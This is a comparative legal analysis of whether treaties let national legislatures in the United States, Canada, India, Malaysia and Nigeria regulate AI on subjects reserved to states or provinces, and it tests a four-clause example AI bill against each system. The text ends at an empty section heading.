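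*The Treaty Problem* (2019), a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, gives another reason for a strong national power. In the eighteenth century a country could lawfully go to war over a broken treaty, and the framers feared that a single disobedient state might drag the others into war. They guarded against abuse by requiring a two-thirds vote in the Senate instead of limiting the subjects of treaties. That requirement is still demanding, though it lost some of its original force when state legislatures stopped choosing senators in 1913.

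Others take a middle course. *Congress's Limited Power to Enforce Treaties* accepts that Congress can enforce treaties but argues that this power is limited enough not to threaten the states unduly. Warshawsky (2024), in *Federalism Constraints on the Treaty Power*, would ask whether a problem is truly interstate or international, whatever its subject. He thinks Congress could probably protect migratory birds today without a treaty. He says toxic chemicals are harder to fit within the commerce power, but that a country may need to ban them at home to persuade its adversaries to do the same.

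That last argument withstands the criticisms best, and it applies well to frontier AI. A government might agree to restrict its own developers in return for another country's promise to restrict theirs, and the bargain would fail if the government lacked the power to carry out its side. No comparable bargain exists over how Ohio's schools mark essays. If the Court ever narrows *Holland*, I think it is more likely to require a real international concern than to reject the power completely, as Scalia did, because it could have decided *Bond* on that basis without casting doubt on the bird treaty.

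### The Senate's terms

Politics has limited the treaty power more than the courts have. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. In the early 1950s Senator John Bricker led a campaign to amend the Constitution and overturn *Holland*, and people who feared that human rights treaties would end racial segregation supported him. In 1954 one version fell one vote short of the required two-thirds in the Senate.

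The Senate has since protected the states by attaching conditions to human rights treaties. When the United States ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, its reservations excluded some duties, including any duty to restrict speech that the Constitution protects. It also attached understandings, which explained how it interpreted other parts, and a declaration that the Covenant's main articles were not self-executing.

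Under one understanding, the federal government would implement the Covenant to the extent that it "exercises legislative and judicial jurisdiction" over a subject, and state and local governments would implement the rest. The first Bush administration told the Senate that it did not intend to use the Covenant to "federalize" state matters. Judge Friedman relied on this history in the Michigan case. A supporter of national power could reply that the argument is circular, because under *Holland* Congress does have jurisdiction to carry out a treaty. But the understanding is good evidence that the senators who approved the Covenant didn't mean to give Congress new powers.

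The United States attached similar terms to the convention on racial discrimination in 1994 and refused to accept any duty to regulate private conduct beyond what its own law already required. That greatly reduces the convention's value for clause A. An American court would also be unlikely to treat the UN committee's detailed advice on police algorithms as something Congress had agreed to carry out.

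Senators would probably want the same protection in an AI treaty, since they voted almost unanimously against the moratorium on state AI laws. The AI Convention's federal clause would allow this protection, but using the clause would weaken any later claim that the treaty required Congress to act.

### Agreements without the Senate

Presidents make most international agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote. These executive agreements can bind the country under international law, but they are a weak basis for expanding the powers of Congress.

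Some international agreements go to both houses for approval by ordinary majorities, as the 2020 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico did. Congress normally approves them under powers it already has, such as its power over foreign commerce. An AI trade agreement made this way could include rules on testing exported software, but Congress could have enacted those rules without the agreement.

A president can also make an agreement alone on matters within the president's own authority, such as recognising a foreign government and settling claims against it. Suppose Britain's proposed Manchester Compact became a binding agreement and the president accepted it without asking the Senate. Congress could argue that it may carry out the compact because the Necessary and Proper Clause covers the president's powers as well as its own. But no Supreme Court decision has allowed Congress to legislate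 in areas reserved to the states on that basis. The strongest defence of *Holland* relies on the Senate's two-thirds vote to protect the states, and an agreement like this would bypass that vote. Under *Medellín*, the president also couldn't enforce the compact against states by order alone.

### Testing the example bill

The table compares what Congress can do now with what a treaty might add.

| | Commerce power alone | What a treaty could add | Remaining obstacle |
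|---|---|---|---|
| **A: private high-risk AI** | Nearly all uses | Some local, non-commercial uses | American reservations; clear wording needed |
| **B: telling people they are dealing with AI** | Nearly all chatbots | Very little | Free speech |
| **C: state agencies' own AI** | Most systems | Systems that agencies build and use locally | Rule against commanding states; federal clause |
| **D: licences for frontier developers** | Yes | Little legal power; a basis for cooperation with other countries | Congress must pass a statute |

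For clause A, a treaty would matter for organisations like the volunteer food bank that writes its own software to decide whom to help. Article 26 of the Covenant gives some support for making the food bank check for racial bias, but the 1992 understandings weaken that support. The AI Convention would be a better basis, provided the United States declared that it would apply the main chapters to private organisations. Few lawmakers are likely to seek a two-thirds Senate vote just to regulate such organisations.

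Clause C would gain more from the treaty. The AI Convention applies to every public authority, so it could support a duty to assess a predictive system that a city's police had built and used only on local crimes. The commerce power is most doubtful in that case. But the treaty would help only if the Senate left out the federal clause, and Congress still could not order states to regulate others.

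Clause B restricts speech by making people disclose something, and no treaty can solve that problem. Courts usually let governments require businesses to give customers factual, uncontroversial information, so a short notice on a bank's chatbot would probably survive. A novelist who runs an interactive character, or a campaign that uses AI to argue with voters, would have a stronger objection. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on displaying signs critical of foreign governments near their embassies. The government had argued that the ban helped it meet its treaty duty to protect diplomats' dignity. The Court held that this duty didn't justify violating free speech, and Article 15 of the AI Convention wouldn't either.

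Clause D is constitutional under almost every view expressed in *Bond*. The commerce power already covers it, which satisfies Scalia's demand for an independent source of authority. If a future treaty required licences, Thomas and Alito could probably accept it too, because dangerous models cross borders and controlling them requires governments to cooperate.

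## Canada: why does a treaty give Ottawa no new power?

A treaty on a provincial subject gives Canada's Parliament no new power. Under the *Labour Conventions* case of 1937, the treaty binds the whole country, but only the provinces can pass the laws that carry it out. Parliament would otherwise have more to gain from a treaty than Congress or the Australian Parliament, because its ordinary powers leave so much private use of AI to the provinces. Courts do accept treaties as evidence that a problem is a matter of national concern, which could help Ottawa regulate frontier models but would hardly help it regulate the use of AI by hospitals or police forces.

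### Section 132 and the Empire's treaties

In 1867 Britain made treaties for its whole empire, and the drafters of Canada's constitution didn't foresee that the country would make its own. Section 132 of the 1867 Act lets Parliament do whatever is "necessary or proper" to carry out Canada's or a province's obligations under treaties between the Empire and foreign countries, even if that means legislating on provincial subjects. Britain had signed the 1916 bird treaty at issue in *Missouri v. Holland* on Canada's behalf, so section 132 covered the Canadian statute that carried it out.

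The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, considered treaties in two cases in the early 1930s. Both were references, in which a government asks a court for its opinion on a legal question. The first concerned a federal aviation law. *POGG and Treaties* (van Ert, 2020) explains that the Privy Council upheld the law chiefly under section 132 because most of it carried out a 1919 convention that the King had ratified for the Empire. The judges added that aviation had become a matter of national importance.

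The *Radio* reference was harder, because Canada had negotiated, signed and ratified the 1927 radiotelegraph convention itself. Section 132 didn't apply, but Viscount Dunedin thought "it comes to the same thing". The 1867 Act didn't mention treaties of Canada's own, so he placed laws to carry them out under Parliament's residual power to legislate for the "peace, order and good government" of Canada. He also gave the narrower ground that Parliament already controlled telegraphs and similar links between provinces, but federal lawyers relied on the broader one.

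### Three labour statutes

In March and April 1935, R. B. Bennett's government ratified three International Labour Organization conventions, and Parliament passed a statute to carry out each of them:

- The **Limitation of Hours of Work Act** implemented a 1919 convention on working hours in industry.
- The **Weekly Rest in Industrial Undertakings Act** implemented a 1921 convention. Employers had to give most industrial workers at least 24 consecutive hours off in every seven days.
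- The **Minimum Wages Act** implemented a 1928 convention. It let the federal cabinet set up machinery to fix wages in trades where pay was exceptionally low and collective agreements didn't regulate it effectively.

Bennett lost the election that October, and his successor, Mackenzie King, asked the courts whether the statutes were valid. The Supreme Court of Canada split three to three in *Reference as to whether the Parliament of Canada had legislative jurisdiction* (1936). Chief Justice Duff, who would have upheld all three statutes, argued that the provinces had never had power to carry out treaties and didn't acquire it when Canada became independent. He pointed to the Empire's 1913 treaty with Japan. The federal Parliament had given it the force of law, and the Privy Council had held that the federal statute overrode an inconsistent British Columbia law.

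Justice Rinfret answered that a civil right remains the same civil right when a government makes an agreement about it with a foreign country. He also thought that Ottawa couldn't properly ratify such conventions without the provinces' consent. Justice Cannon said that if Canada's new international position required new federal powers, the country should amend its constitution.

The case then went to the Privy Council in London, where Ontario, New Brunswick and British Columbia opposed the federal government. In *The Attorney General of Canada v The Attorney General of Ontario*, decided on 28 January 1937, Lord Atkin held all three statutes invalid.

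He began by distinguishing making a treaty from performing it. The cabinet makes the treaty, but if performing it means changing the law, a legislature has to act. In a federation, that may mean several legislatures, most of which the federal cabinet doesn't control.

Section 132 didn't apply because it covers Empire treaties, and Canada had ratified the conventions as an independent country. Federal lawyers argued that the duties came from the Treaty of Versailles, the Empire treaty that had set up the labour organisation. Atkin replied that Versailles left Canada free to accept or refuse each convention, so Canada had no duty to legislate until it ratified one.

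The residual power did not help either, because it covers only subjects outside the provinces' exclusive list. Wages and hours were on that list, under "property and civil rights in the province", but radio was not. Atkin wrote that, for the purpose of dividing powers, "there is no such thing as treaty legislation as such". Ottawa could not "merely by making promises to foreign countries, clothe itself with legislative authority" that the constitution denied it. He thought only an extraordinary danger, such as an epidemic, could displace the normal division of powers.

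A second judgment of the same day, *Attorney-general Of Canada v. Attorney-general Of Ontario And Ors* (1937), shows the rule's effect. In it, Atkin also struck down a federal unemployment insurance scheme. The scheme's preamble cited Versailles, but federal counsel conceded that no treaty required the scheme. Like the other statutes, it failed because it regulated contracts of employment. A 1940 constitutional amendment gave Parliament power over unemployment insurance, but Canada has never adopted a similar amendment for treaties.

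### Bound by the conventions, without power to carry them out

The ruling left the three ratifications in force. Canada could have withdrawn from the conventions, but according to *Les aspects constitutionnels de la ratification des conventions de l'O.I.T* (Wanczycki, 1969), it stayed in them and hoped the provinces would legislate. By 1969 federal and provincial laws broadly complied with the conventions on weekly rest and minimum wages, but still not fully with the one on working hours, which Canada had promised to carry out 34 years earlier.

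Wanczycki, an official in the federal labour department, also describes how Ottawa learned to avoid the problem. Before ratifying a labour convention on a shared subject, it compared every province's law with the text and waited until virtually all of them conformed, which was slow. By the end of 1968, the International Labour Organisation had adopted 128 conventions. Canada had ratified 17 on purely federal subjects, many of them about seafarers, and had recently ratified three more on shared subjects, including one on discrimination at work.

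### Doubts in the Supreme Court

Appeals to London ended in 1949, and some Canadian judges then considered abandoning the rule. The Supreme Court came closest in *MacDonald v. Vapor Canada* (1977). A company had sued a former employee under a federal ban on dishonest business practices, and the federal government defended the ban partly as implementing an international convention on industrial property. Chief Justice Laskin quoted Dunedin's *Radio* opinion with approval. But he said that if Parliament could implement treaties in provincial fields, it would have to do so expressly, and Parliament hadn't said that this ban was meant to implement one. The Court struck down the ban.

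Laskin's remarks alarmed defenders of the provinces. Bonenfant (1977), in *L'étanchéité de l'A.A.N.B. est-elle menacée?*, borrowed Atkin's metaphor to ask whether the constitution's watertight division of powers was under threat. In *Schneider* (1982), a challenge to British Columbia's law on compulsory heroin treatment, Justice Dickson called the supposed treaty power "questionable" but again didn't rule it out. Armand de Mestral, a law professor, warned that the Court had taken a very risky position and should retreat from it while it could.

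The Supreme Court has since followed *Labour Conventions*, though without saying that Laskin was wrong. In *Crown Zellerbach* (1988), a case about dumping at sea, the federal government stopped arguing for a treaty power. Justice Le Dain surveyed the earlier cases on the residual power but left out *Vapor Canada*. In the 2021 carbon pricing reference, a majority of six judges said that Parliament has no free-standing power to implement treaties, citing *Labour Conventions*. An AI statute that depended on such a power would therefore have to overcome that statement as well as the British judgment from the 1930s.

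### Should the Court overturn the rule?

Strom and Finkle (1993), two federal policy analysts writing in a personal capacity, make the fullest case for overturning the rule. In *Treaty Implementation*, they argue that it makes Ottawa negotiate with foreign governments and the provinces at the same time. During the free trade talks of the 1980s, Ottawa faced the United States, which bought about 76 per cent of Canada's exports, while Canada bought about 14 per cent of America's. Ottawa also had to bargain with the provinces over anything they might later have to carry out. American negotiators knew this and could use it to their advantage.

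Strom and Finkle add that governments now cooperate on far more subjects than anyone expected in 1867, and that the constitution's interpretation should develop accordingly. This argument applies well to AI, because a foreign government that agrees to restrict its own companies wants assurance that Canada can restrict Canadian ones. A statute would provide more assurance than a promise to consult ten provinces.

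Their evidence of actual harm is weaker. They admit it's hard to know what Canada failed to obtain in any negotiation, and that other scholars point to its good record of joining major treaties. Many of the treaties where reliability matters most cover subjects Parliament already controls. For example, Parliament could implement the Chemical Weapons Convention by statute in 1995 because it has power over criminal law and foreign trade.

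The comparison with Australia that Strom and Finkle rely on also has a gap. An Australian judge who upholds a treaty-based law is interpreting the words "external affairs" in the constitution, but a Canadian judge has no such words to interpret. The Canadian judge would have to explain why a treaty overrides the word "exclusively" in section 92, which lists the subjects on which provinces can legislate.

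Van Ert, a lawyer, thinks that reversing the rule would "radically reshape" the division of powers. He doubts that the judges in *Vapor Canada* realised how many treaties Canada makes each year and how many affect provincial subjects. Canada also lacks the check that supporters of *Missouri v. Holland* rely on, because the federal cabinet can ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament. Since 2008 the cabinet's policy has been to table treaties in the House of Commons with a memorandum on their implications for the provinces, but van Ert found in 2020 that it didn't publish those memoranda online. Without the rule, ministers could expand Parliament's powers by ratifying a treaty, and few people would notice.

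### Quebec's Gérin-Lajoie doctrine

Quebec's governments have defended the 1937 rule and also claimed the power to make treaties on subjects the province controls. In April 1965, just after Quebec made an education agreement with France, deputy premier Paul Gérin-Lajoie told foreign consuls in Montreal that if Quebec alone could carry out a treaty on a subject such as education, it should also be able to negotiate and sign one. Ottawa rejected this doctrine and maintained that only the federal government could make treaties, but Quebec governments of every party have supported the doctrine since.

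The doctrine draws some support from a question Atkin left undecided. He held that the provinces must carry out treaties on their subjects, but didn't rule on their argument that Ottawa lacked authority to make such treaties. In practice, foreign countries deal with Ottawa on binding treaties, and Quebec makes its own less formal agreements, including one that linked its carbon market with California's. The Trump administration sued California over that agreement in 2019 and lost (Bradley 2023, *State International Agreements*).

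Quebec has also put part of the doctrine into statute. Since 2002, the Quebec government has had to make a formal order before it considers itself bound by a treaty on a provincial subject, and the National Assembly must first approve important treaties. The AI Convention would probably need that approval, because it covers the province's schools, hospitals and police. A refusal wouldn't release Canada from the treaty, but Ottawa could not legally make Quebec comply. A federal government that asked the Supreme Court to overturn *Labour Conventions* would be challenging the basis of this arrangement, which helps explain why none has tried recently.

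### Treaties as evidence of national concern

Parliament can legislate on matters of national concern under its residual power, and a treaty may help show that a matter is one of them. In *Johannesson* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down by-laws that kept a pilot from building an airfield near Winnipeg. The Empire's aviation treaty had lapsed by then, so section 132 no longer applied. Justice Kerwin cited Canada's own 1944 aviation treaty as one of several signs that flying was a national matter; others included the federal statute, the pilot's affidavit and common knowledge.

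*Crown Zellerbach* shows that a treaty has little legal effect when a court uses it in this way. A logging company had dumped waste in the sea inside British Columbia without a federal permit, and the Court upheld the permit requirement by four votes to three. Le Dain considered marine pollution a national concern because it crosses boundaries, not because Canada had signed a treaty about it. The 1972 convention on dumping supported the narrower point that dumping at sea is a separate form of pollution with its own scientific features, and so did a non-binding United Nations report.

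The convention didn't apply to the waters in question because it excluded each country's internal waters. That would have been a serious objection in Australia, where a law under the external affairs power must carry out the treaty. It didn't matter in Canada, because the treaty was only evidence about the problem. The boundary between salt and fresh water gave the federal power what Ecolex, a database of environmental law, summarises as "ascertainable and reasonable limits".

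Three provincial courts of appeal disagreed about the federal carbon pricing law before the Supreme Court settled the question. According to Van Ert, Saskatchewan's court upheld the law three to two, Ontario's upheld it four to one, and Alberta's ruled against it four to one. The federal government had cited the Paris Agreement and the UN climate convention, along with the Kyoto Protocol, which Canada had left, and the Copenhagen Accord, which was non-binding.

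In 2021 the Supreme Court's majority accepted that international agreements, depending on their content, may help to show that a problem extends beyond the provinces and differs in kind from provincial matters. But the federal government still had to prove that the provinces couldn't deal with the problem themselves and that a federal law wouldn't take too much power from them, and signing the Paris Agreement didn't prove either point.

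### Could AI meet that test?

The AI Convention would be poor evidence for a general federal AI law because it covers so many uses in government and business. That range suggests that AI is used across many fields, which is why Pelletier denied that it has the "singleness" the Court requires. The dumping convention was useful in *Crown Zellerbach* because it treated dumping as distinct from other activities.

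A treaty on frontier models could do the same for clause D, the licence for frontier developers. If it identified those models by computing power, it would supply a limit comparable to the line between salt and fresh water. It could also show that one country's failure to regulate endangers others, and a court might infer that one province's failure would endanger the rest. Parliament would have a better chance if it claimed power only over minimum safety standards for these models, much as it claimed power only over a minimum price for carbon.

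Because courts treat these documents as evidence, Canada might not have to wait for a ratified treaty. A detailed declaration from Britain's G20 presidency, or a scientific report on how frontier models could help people make weapons, might be nearly as useful. But neither kind of document would make a hospital's scheduling software a matter of national concern.

### Signing and ratifying the AI Convention

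Ottawa now consults the provinces on treaties well beyond labour. Canada joined the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1976 after the provinces agreed. But the constitution doesn't require their agreement, and in 1991 Canada ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child without Alberta's formal support, which came in 1999.

Some treaties let Canada bring provinces in gradually. The 1980 Hague convention on child abduction took effect in four provinces in December 1983, and Canada extended it to the others as they passed the necessary laws. A federal clause instead binds the country from the start but reduces its obligations on provincial subjects.

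The federal government consulted the public on the AI Convention negotiations from 27 November 2023 to 10 January 2024, before there was a final text, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Canada treaty negotiations on artificial intelligence at the Council of Europe*. Sookman (September 2024) complained in *Convention on AI ensuring human rights and democracy* that the government had held no formal consultation on whether to join the treaty or how to implement it.

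A month later the foreign ministry said it was consulting provinces, territories and Indigenous groups about signing. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada mulls signing up to first global treaty on AI* that few of them had taken a public position. Yukon was in favour, while Quebec and Nova Scotia were still analysing the text. British Columbia, New Brunswick and Saskatchewan declined to comment, citing election rules.

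Canada signed the convention in Paris on 11 February 2025. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that Ottawa had "engaged with provinces and territories" and would continue to do so during implementation, but does not say that they had agreed. The federal AI bill, which would have implemented part of the treaty, had died about five weeks earlier.

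Canada hasn't ratified the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. In June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy worth more than $2.3 billion, but ActuIA, a French trade publication, reports that critics consider the framework largely voluntary.

If Ottawa followed its old practice for labour conventions, it would wait to ratify the AI Convention until every province complied. The Convention makes compliance easier by letting provinces use policies and guidance as well as statutes. Ottawa could also ratify sooner by using the Convention's federal clause, Article 33. Parliament would lose no domestic power by this, since the treaty wouldn't have given it any, but Canada would be making a weaker commitment to other countries.

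A declaration applying the Convention's main chapters to every private company would give Ottawa a duty covering local employers and clinics but, unlike in Australia, no new power to regulate them. A cautious government would get the provinces' agreement first or choose the weaker option of "other appropriate measures".

### Testing the example bill

| | What Parliament can already do | Power added by the AI Convention | Value of a treaty as evidence |
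|---|---|---|---|
| **A: private high-risk AI** | Regulate cross-border sales and federal industries; prohibit some dangerous conduct | None | Slight; the clause covers too many different activities |
| **B: telling people they are dealing with AI** | Probably make deception an offence | None | Slight; may help to show a legitimate criminal law purpose |
| **C: state agencies' own AI** | Attach conditions to federal money | None | Almost none |
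| **D: licences for frontier developers** | Probably license them, if the law targets national risks | None | Slight now; considerable under a treaty on frontier models |

Parliament could enact a reduced version of clause A today, but that version would have to leave out private clinics and local employers, and ratifying the Convention wouldn't change that. Covering them would take provincial laws. The provinces could agree on a common text, as Australian jurisdictions did for workplace safety, but any province could later change its version.

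For clause B, Article 15 of the Convention might help federal lawyers show that hiding the use of AI is a real harm and that Parliament isn't merely regulating customer service. They could probably show that with evidence of fraud anyway.

The Canadian and Australian rules differ most in practice on Clause C. The same article on risk assessment could let Canberra regulate a state police force's software but would give Ottawa no authority over the software Ontario's police use. Ottawa could still assess AI in federal departments and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and offer the provinces money to do the same.

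Clause D has the best prospects, because Parliament can combine its trade, criminal law and national concern powers and doesn't need a new power from the treaty. Federal lawyers would do better to collect evidence of what frontier models can do, and of why a single province couldn't contain the damage, than to rely on Canada's signature of a convention that barely covers the development of those models.

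## India, Malaysia and Nigeria: what if the constitution answers in express words?

Because Canada's constitution has no wording on treaties that Canada makes for itself, judges had to decide who carries them out. The constitutions of India, Malaysia and Nigeria expressly let the national legislature carry out treaties on subjects that belong to the states. India's Parliament can act alone, Malaysia's must first consult the states, and Nigeria's National Assembly needs the approval of most state assemblies.

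### India's Article 253

Article 253 of *The Constitution of India* lets Parliament make any law, for all or part of the country, to implement a treaty. It also covers "any decision made at any international conference, association or other body", a provision with no equivalent in the Australian or Canadian constitution. The power applies "notwithstanding" the earlier provisions of the same chapter, including the one that gives the states exclusive control of subjects on the state list.

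Under the British statute of 1935 that previously governed India, the central legislature needed the consent of a province's governor before it could use the treaty power in that province. The 1948 draft constitution dropped this safeguard. The drafting history in *Legislation for giving effect to international agreements* shows that the framers then added the words about conference decisions.

Several Indian statutes begin by reciting an international decision that they implement:

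- The **Air (Prevention and Control of Pollution) Act 1981** cites decisions of the UN Conference on the Human Environment, held in Stockholm in 1972.
- The **Environment (Protection) Act 1986** cites the same conference in support of much wider powers. The central government can set pollution standards, restrict where industries operate and give binding directions to any authority.
- The **Persons with Disabilities Act 1995** implemented a proclamation from a regional UN meeting in Beijing in 1992. Relief of disabled people is on the state list, yet the Act made state governments reserve jobs for them.
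- The **Information Technology Act 2000** cites a 1997 resolution of the UN General Assembly, which recommended a model law on electronic commerce.

None of these statutes cites a treaty as its source. The information technology statute is the weakest precedent for extending Parliament's power, because Parliament could have passed it under its ordinary powers over communications and contracts. The environmental statutes are stronger precedents. When Parliament legislated on water pollution, a state subject, in 1974, it used a slower procedure in which a dozen states first requested the law and the others could adopt it later. Article 253 let Parliament regulate air pollution without a request from any state.

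### What limits have the courts set?

India's Supreme Court has been willing to accept these recitals without close scrutiny. In a 1996 case about coastal shrimp farms, it held that the 1986 Act implemented the Stockholm decisions, was enacted under Article 253 and prevailed over state laws. It did not compare the Act with the conference documents provision by provision, which is how Australia's High Court checks a statute against its treaty.

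*Maganbhai v Union of India* (1969) concerned the government's power to act without a statute. An international tribunal had awarded Pakistan about a tenth of a disputed area in the Rann of Kutch, and the petitioners argued that India could hand it over only by amending the constitution. The Court disagreed, because the award settled where the boundary ran and did not give away Indian territory. Justice Shah added that Article 253 gives Parliament legislative power that it might otherwise lack, but doesn't require a statute for every treaty. The government does need a statute to restrict people's rights or change the law, so it would need one for clause A of the example bill, which places duties on private companies.

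Article 253 doesn't let Parliament alter the constitution. In 1960 the Court advised that an agreement to transfer Indian territory to Pakistan required a constitutional amendment, and Parliament passed one. The article also doesn't override fundamental rights, which are in a different part of the constitution from the provisions it sets aside. Despite the Information Technology Act's international recital, the Court in 2015 struck down a section that made "grossly offensive" online messages a crime, because it violated free speech.

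A treaty can also have some effect in India without a statute. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *India and Treaties* describes an older line of cases in which treaties did not bind Indian courts until legislation implemented them, and a shift after 1978 towards using international norms. In *Vishaka* (1997), for instance, the Supreme Court drew on the UN convention on discrimination against women to issue binding rules on sexual harassment at work, which applied until Parliament legislated in 2013. Judges might issue similar rules if an AI system violated a fundamental right, but they would be unlikely to create a licensing scheme.

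### Was the New Delhi Declaration a "decision"?

India hosted an AI summit in February 2026 that produced the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed it, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a higher total of 91. Because India's constitution expressly mentions decisions made at international conferences, the declaration might support national legislation on state subjects there, which it could not do in most federations.

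The precedents favour the Indian government. The Stockholm declaration wasn't binding either, and the Beijing proclamation of 1992 came from a smaller meeting than the AI summit. The framers also listed decisions separately from treaties, so a decision presumably doesn't have to be a treaty. India's public broadcaster reported that the summit had "adopted" the text (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), and conferences normally make decisions by adopting texts.

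A state government could reply that the summit decided nothing. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls the declaration nonbinding, and Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. A revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration 2026* (2026), referred to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". The declaration also stresses respect for national sovereignty. A lawyer could even make the technical argument that countries didn't make the declaration "at" the conference, because it came out on Saturday 21 February and the summit, by the broadcaster's account, had ended the day before.

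An Indian court would probably accept the declaration as a decision, given how generously Indian courts treated the Stockholm conference. The government would have more difficulty showing that a particular law implements it. The Stockholm conference produced 26 principles and an action plan of 109 recommendations, many of them for governments to control pollution. A general wish for secure and trustworthy AI doesn't require a state police force to assess its software, and a country could pursue the same aim by funding research.

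UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence would be a better basis. UNESCO's 193 member countries adopted it in November 2021. It recommends that governments introduce impact assessments for AI systems and ensure that people can tell whether they are dealing with a machine. It isn't binding, but it comes from a permanent international body and deals with the subjects of clauses A, B and C. Article 253 could therefore support a law whose validity would be doubtful in Australia, where judges have questioned whether a recommendation is enough without an underlying treaty.

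### India's AI policy doesn't use the power

The Indian government hasn't needed to test this argument. In the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published that November, a committee appointed by the information technology ministry concluded that existing laws on data protection, consumer protection, crime and other subjects could deal with many AI risks, and that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage. It preferred voluntary measures and targeted amendments, and left new laws on emerging risks to the long term. The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) stressed in December that the guidelines created no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies.

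India does have binding rules on synthetic AI content, which took effect on 20 February 2026, while the summit was meeting, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in India*. The government made them under the Information Technology Act 2000. They overlap with clause B, although a label on an artificial video is different from a notice that a chatbot is a machine. The rules don't depend on Article 253, because Parliament's power over communications is enough. India still has no general AI statute that could rely on Article 253.

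### Malaysia: consultation and protected subjects

Malaysia's Article 76 resembles India's rule but has conditions. Parliament may legislate on state-list subjects to implement a treaty or "any decision of an international organisation of which the Federation is a member". UNESCO is such an organisation, but a summit like the one in New Delhi isn't. BIICL and CIL's *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice of Malaysia* (2012) sets out two restrictions. Parliament can't use this power for Islamic law, Malay custom, or native law and custom in Sabah and Sarawak. The federal government must also consult every state concerned before introducing the bill in either house.

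Malaysia's federal list separately includes implementing treaties, with no mention of consulting the states. The Centre for International Law's *Malaysia's Country Report* (2010) reads that entry as giving Parliament power to make treaties operate within the country. The entry alone probably would not let the federal government skip consultation on a bill that deals with a state subject, because Article 76 allows Parliament to legislate on those subjects "only" in the ways it lists, and Article 74 makes Parliament's general powers subject to such restrictions.

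Parliament needs a treaty less than this suggests. The lists in Constitute Project's *Malaysia 1957 (rev. 1996)* give it power over trade, industry, companies, telecommunications, labour, hospitals, education, the police and scientific research. The states control Islamic law, land, agriculture, forests, local government and their own administration. They also hold the residual power, which would cover AI if it were an entirely new subject, but the argument that it is one is no more convincing here than in Canada.

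The treaty power also may not let the federal government enforce the laws Parliament passes under it. Under Article 80, the federal government's executive authority generally doesn't extend to subjects on the state list. Parliament might require a city council to assess its planning software but have to leave inspection to state officials. Article 81 obliges each state to use its executive authority in compliance with federal law. If Parliament gives state officials enforcement duties, the federal government must pay them for the work.

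### Malaysia's AI Governance Bill

Malaysia's planned AI law appears to rest on ordinary federal powers. The National AI Office published a consultation paper on 10 July 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) describes a proposed central AI authority and three levels of risk. The bill would prohibit systems intended to cause harm. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to assess and reduce risks, keep documents and provide human oversight, much as in clause A.

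The paper's reasons are domestic. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), a Malaysian law firm, the office wanted to replace voluntary guidelines with enforceable duties and worried that separate rules for each sector would be inconsistent. Neither firm mentions a treaty or Article 76. The proposed definition of harm covers death, injury, breaches of written law and the unlawful loss of liberties protected by Malaysia's constitution. To defend the law later as implementing a treaty, the government would have to connect these categories to an international duty.

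The bill was not yet before Parliament in late November. In September, Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo expected to introduce it no later than the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reports that he told Parliament on 24 November that the bill would include incident reporting, and that the government was preparing crisis protocols for risks such as children's emotional dependence on chatbots. Parliament could regulate such chatbots through its power over telecommunications, though it shares power over the protection of children with the states.

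### Nigeria: most state assemblies must approve

Nigeria gives its states far more control. Section 12 of the 1999 constitution, set out in Jurist.ng's *Section 12 of the Constitution of the Federal Republic of Nigeria*, gives a treaty the force of law only to the extent that the National Assembly enacts it. For subjects on the exclusive national list, an ordinary statute is enough. The National Assembly may also implement a treaty on other subjects, but the bill can't go to the president until a majority of the state assemblies, at least 19 of 36, ratify it.

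By contrast, the National Assembly passed the Child's Rights Act 2003 to carry out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and its African counterpart, but without the approvals that would have extended it to every state. The Conversation's *Why the Child's Rights Act still doesn't apply throughout Nigeria* explains that children's issues belong to the states, so each state legislature had to adopt the Act for itself.

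Adoption was slow and uneven. By 2010, 24 states had passed their own versions, according to the UN committee findings quoted in CRIN's *NIGERIA*. When The Conversation published its article, the number was still only 25, and the 11 remaining states were all in the north. More have followed since. Some states also changed the text. Akwa Ibom, for example, defined a child as someone under 16 instead of 18.

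The constitution wasn't the only cause of delay, since many politicians and religious leaders in the north opposed the Act's minimum marriage age of 18. Ogunde (2017), in a doctoral thesis, blames both the constitutional arrangement and cultural attitudes to children. Section 12 would probably have worked faster than state-by-state adoption, because 24 states had acted by 2010 and a nationwide law needed only 19. If their assemblies had ratified the national bill instead, it would have bound the reluctant states too.

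The National Assembly can sometimes avoid a vote in the state assemblies. Kogi and more than a dozen other states argued that the statute establishing Nigeria's main anti-corruption agency was invalid because it implemented a UN convention without the assemblies' approval. In November 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed their case, holding that the statute was an ordinary act of the National Assembly and the states didn't need to ratify it. An AI law would therefore be safer if the National Assembly could defend it under its existing powers rather than as a treaty law.

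Those powers are considerable. The exclusive list includes companies, trade between states, labour, banking, insurance and telecommunications. In early 2026 Nigerian lawmakers were considering a digital economy bill, and most of its AI provisions could rest on these subjects. The Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 already gives people some protection against decisions based solely on automated processing.

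### Testing the example bill

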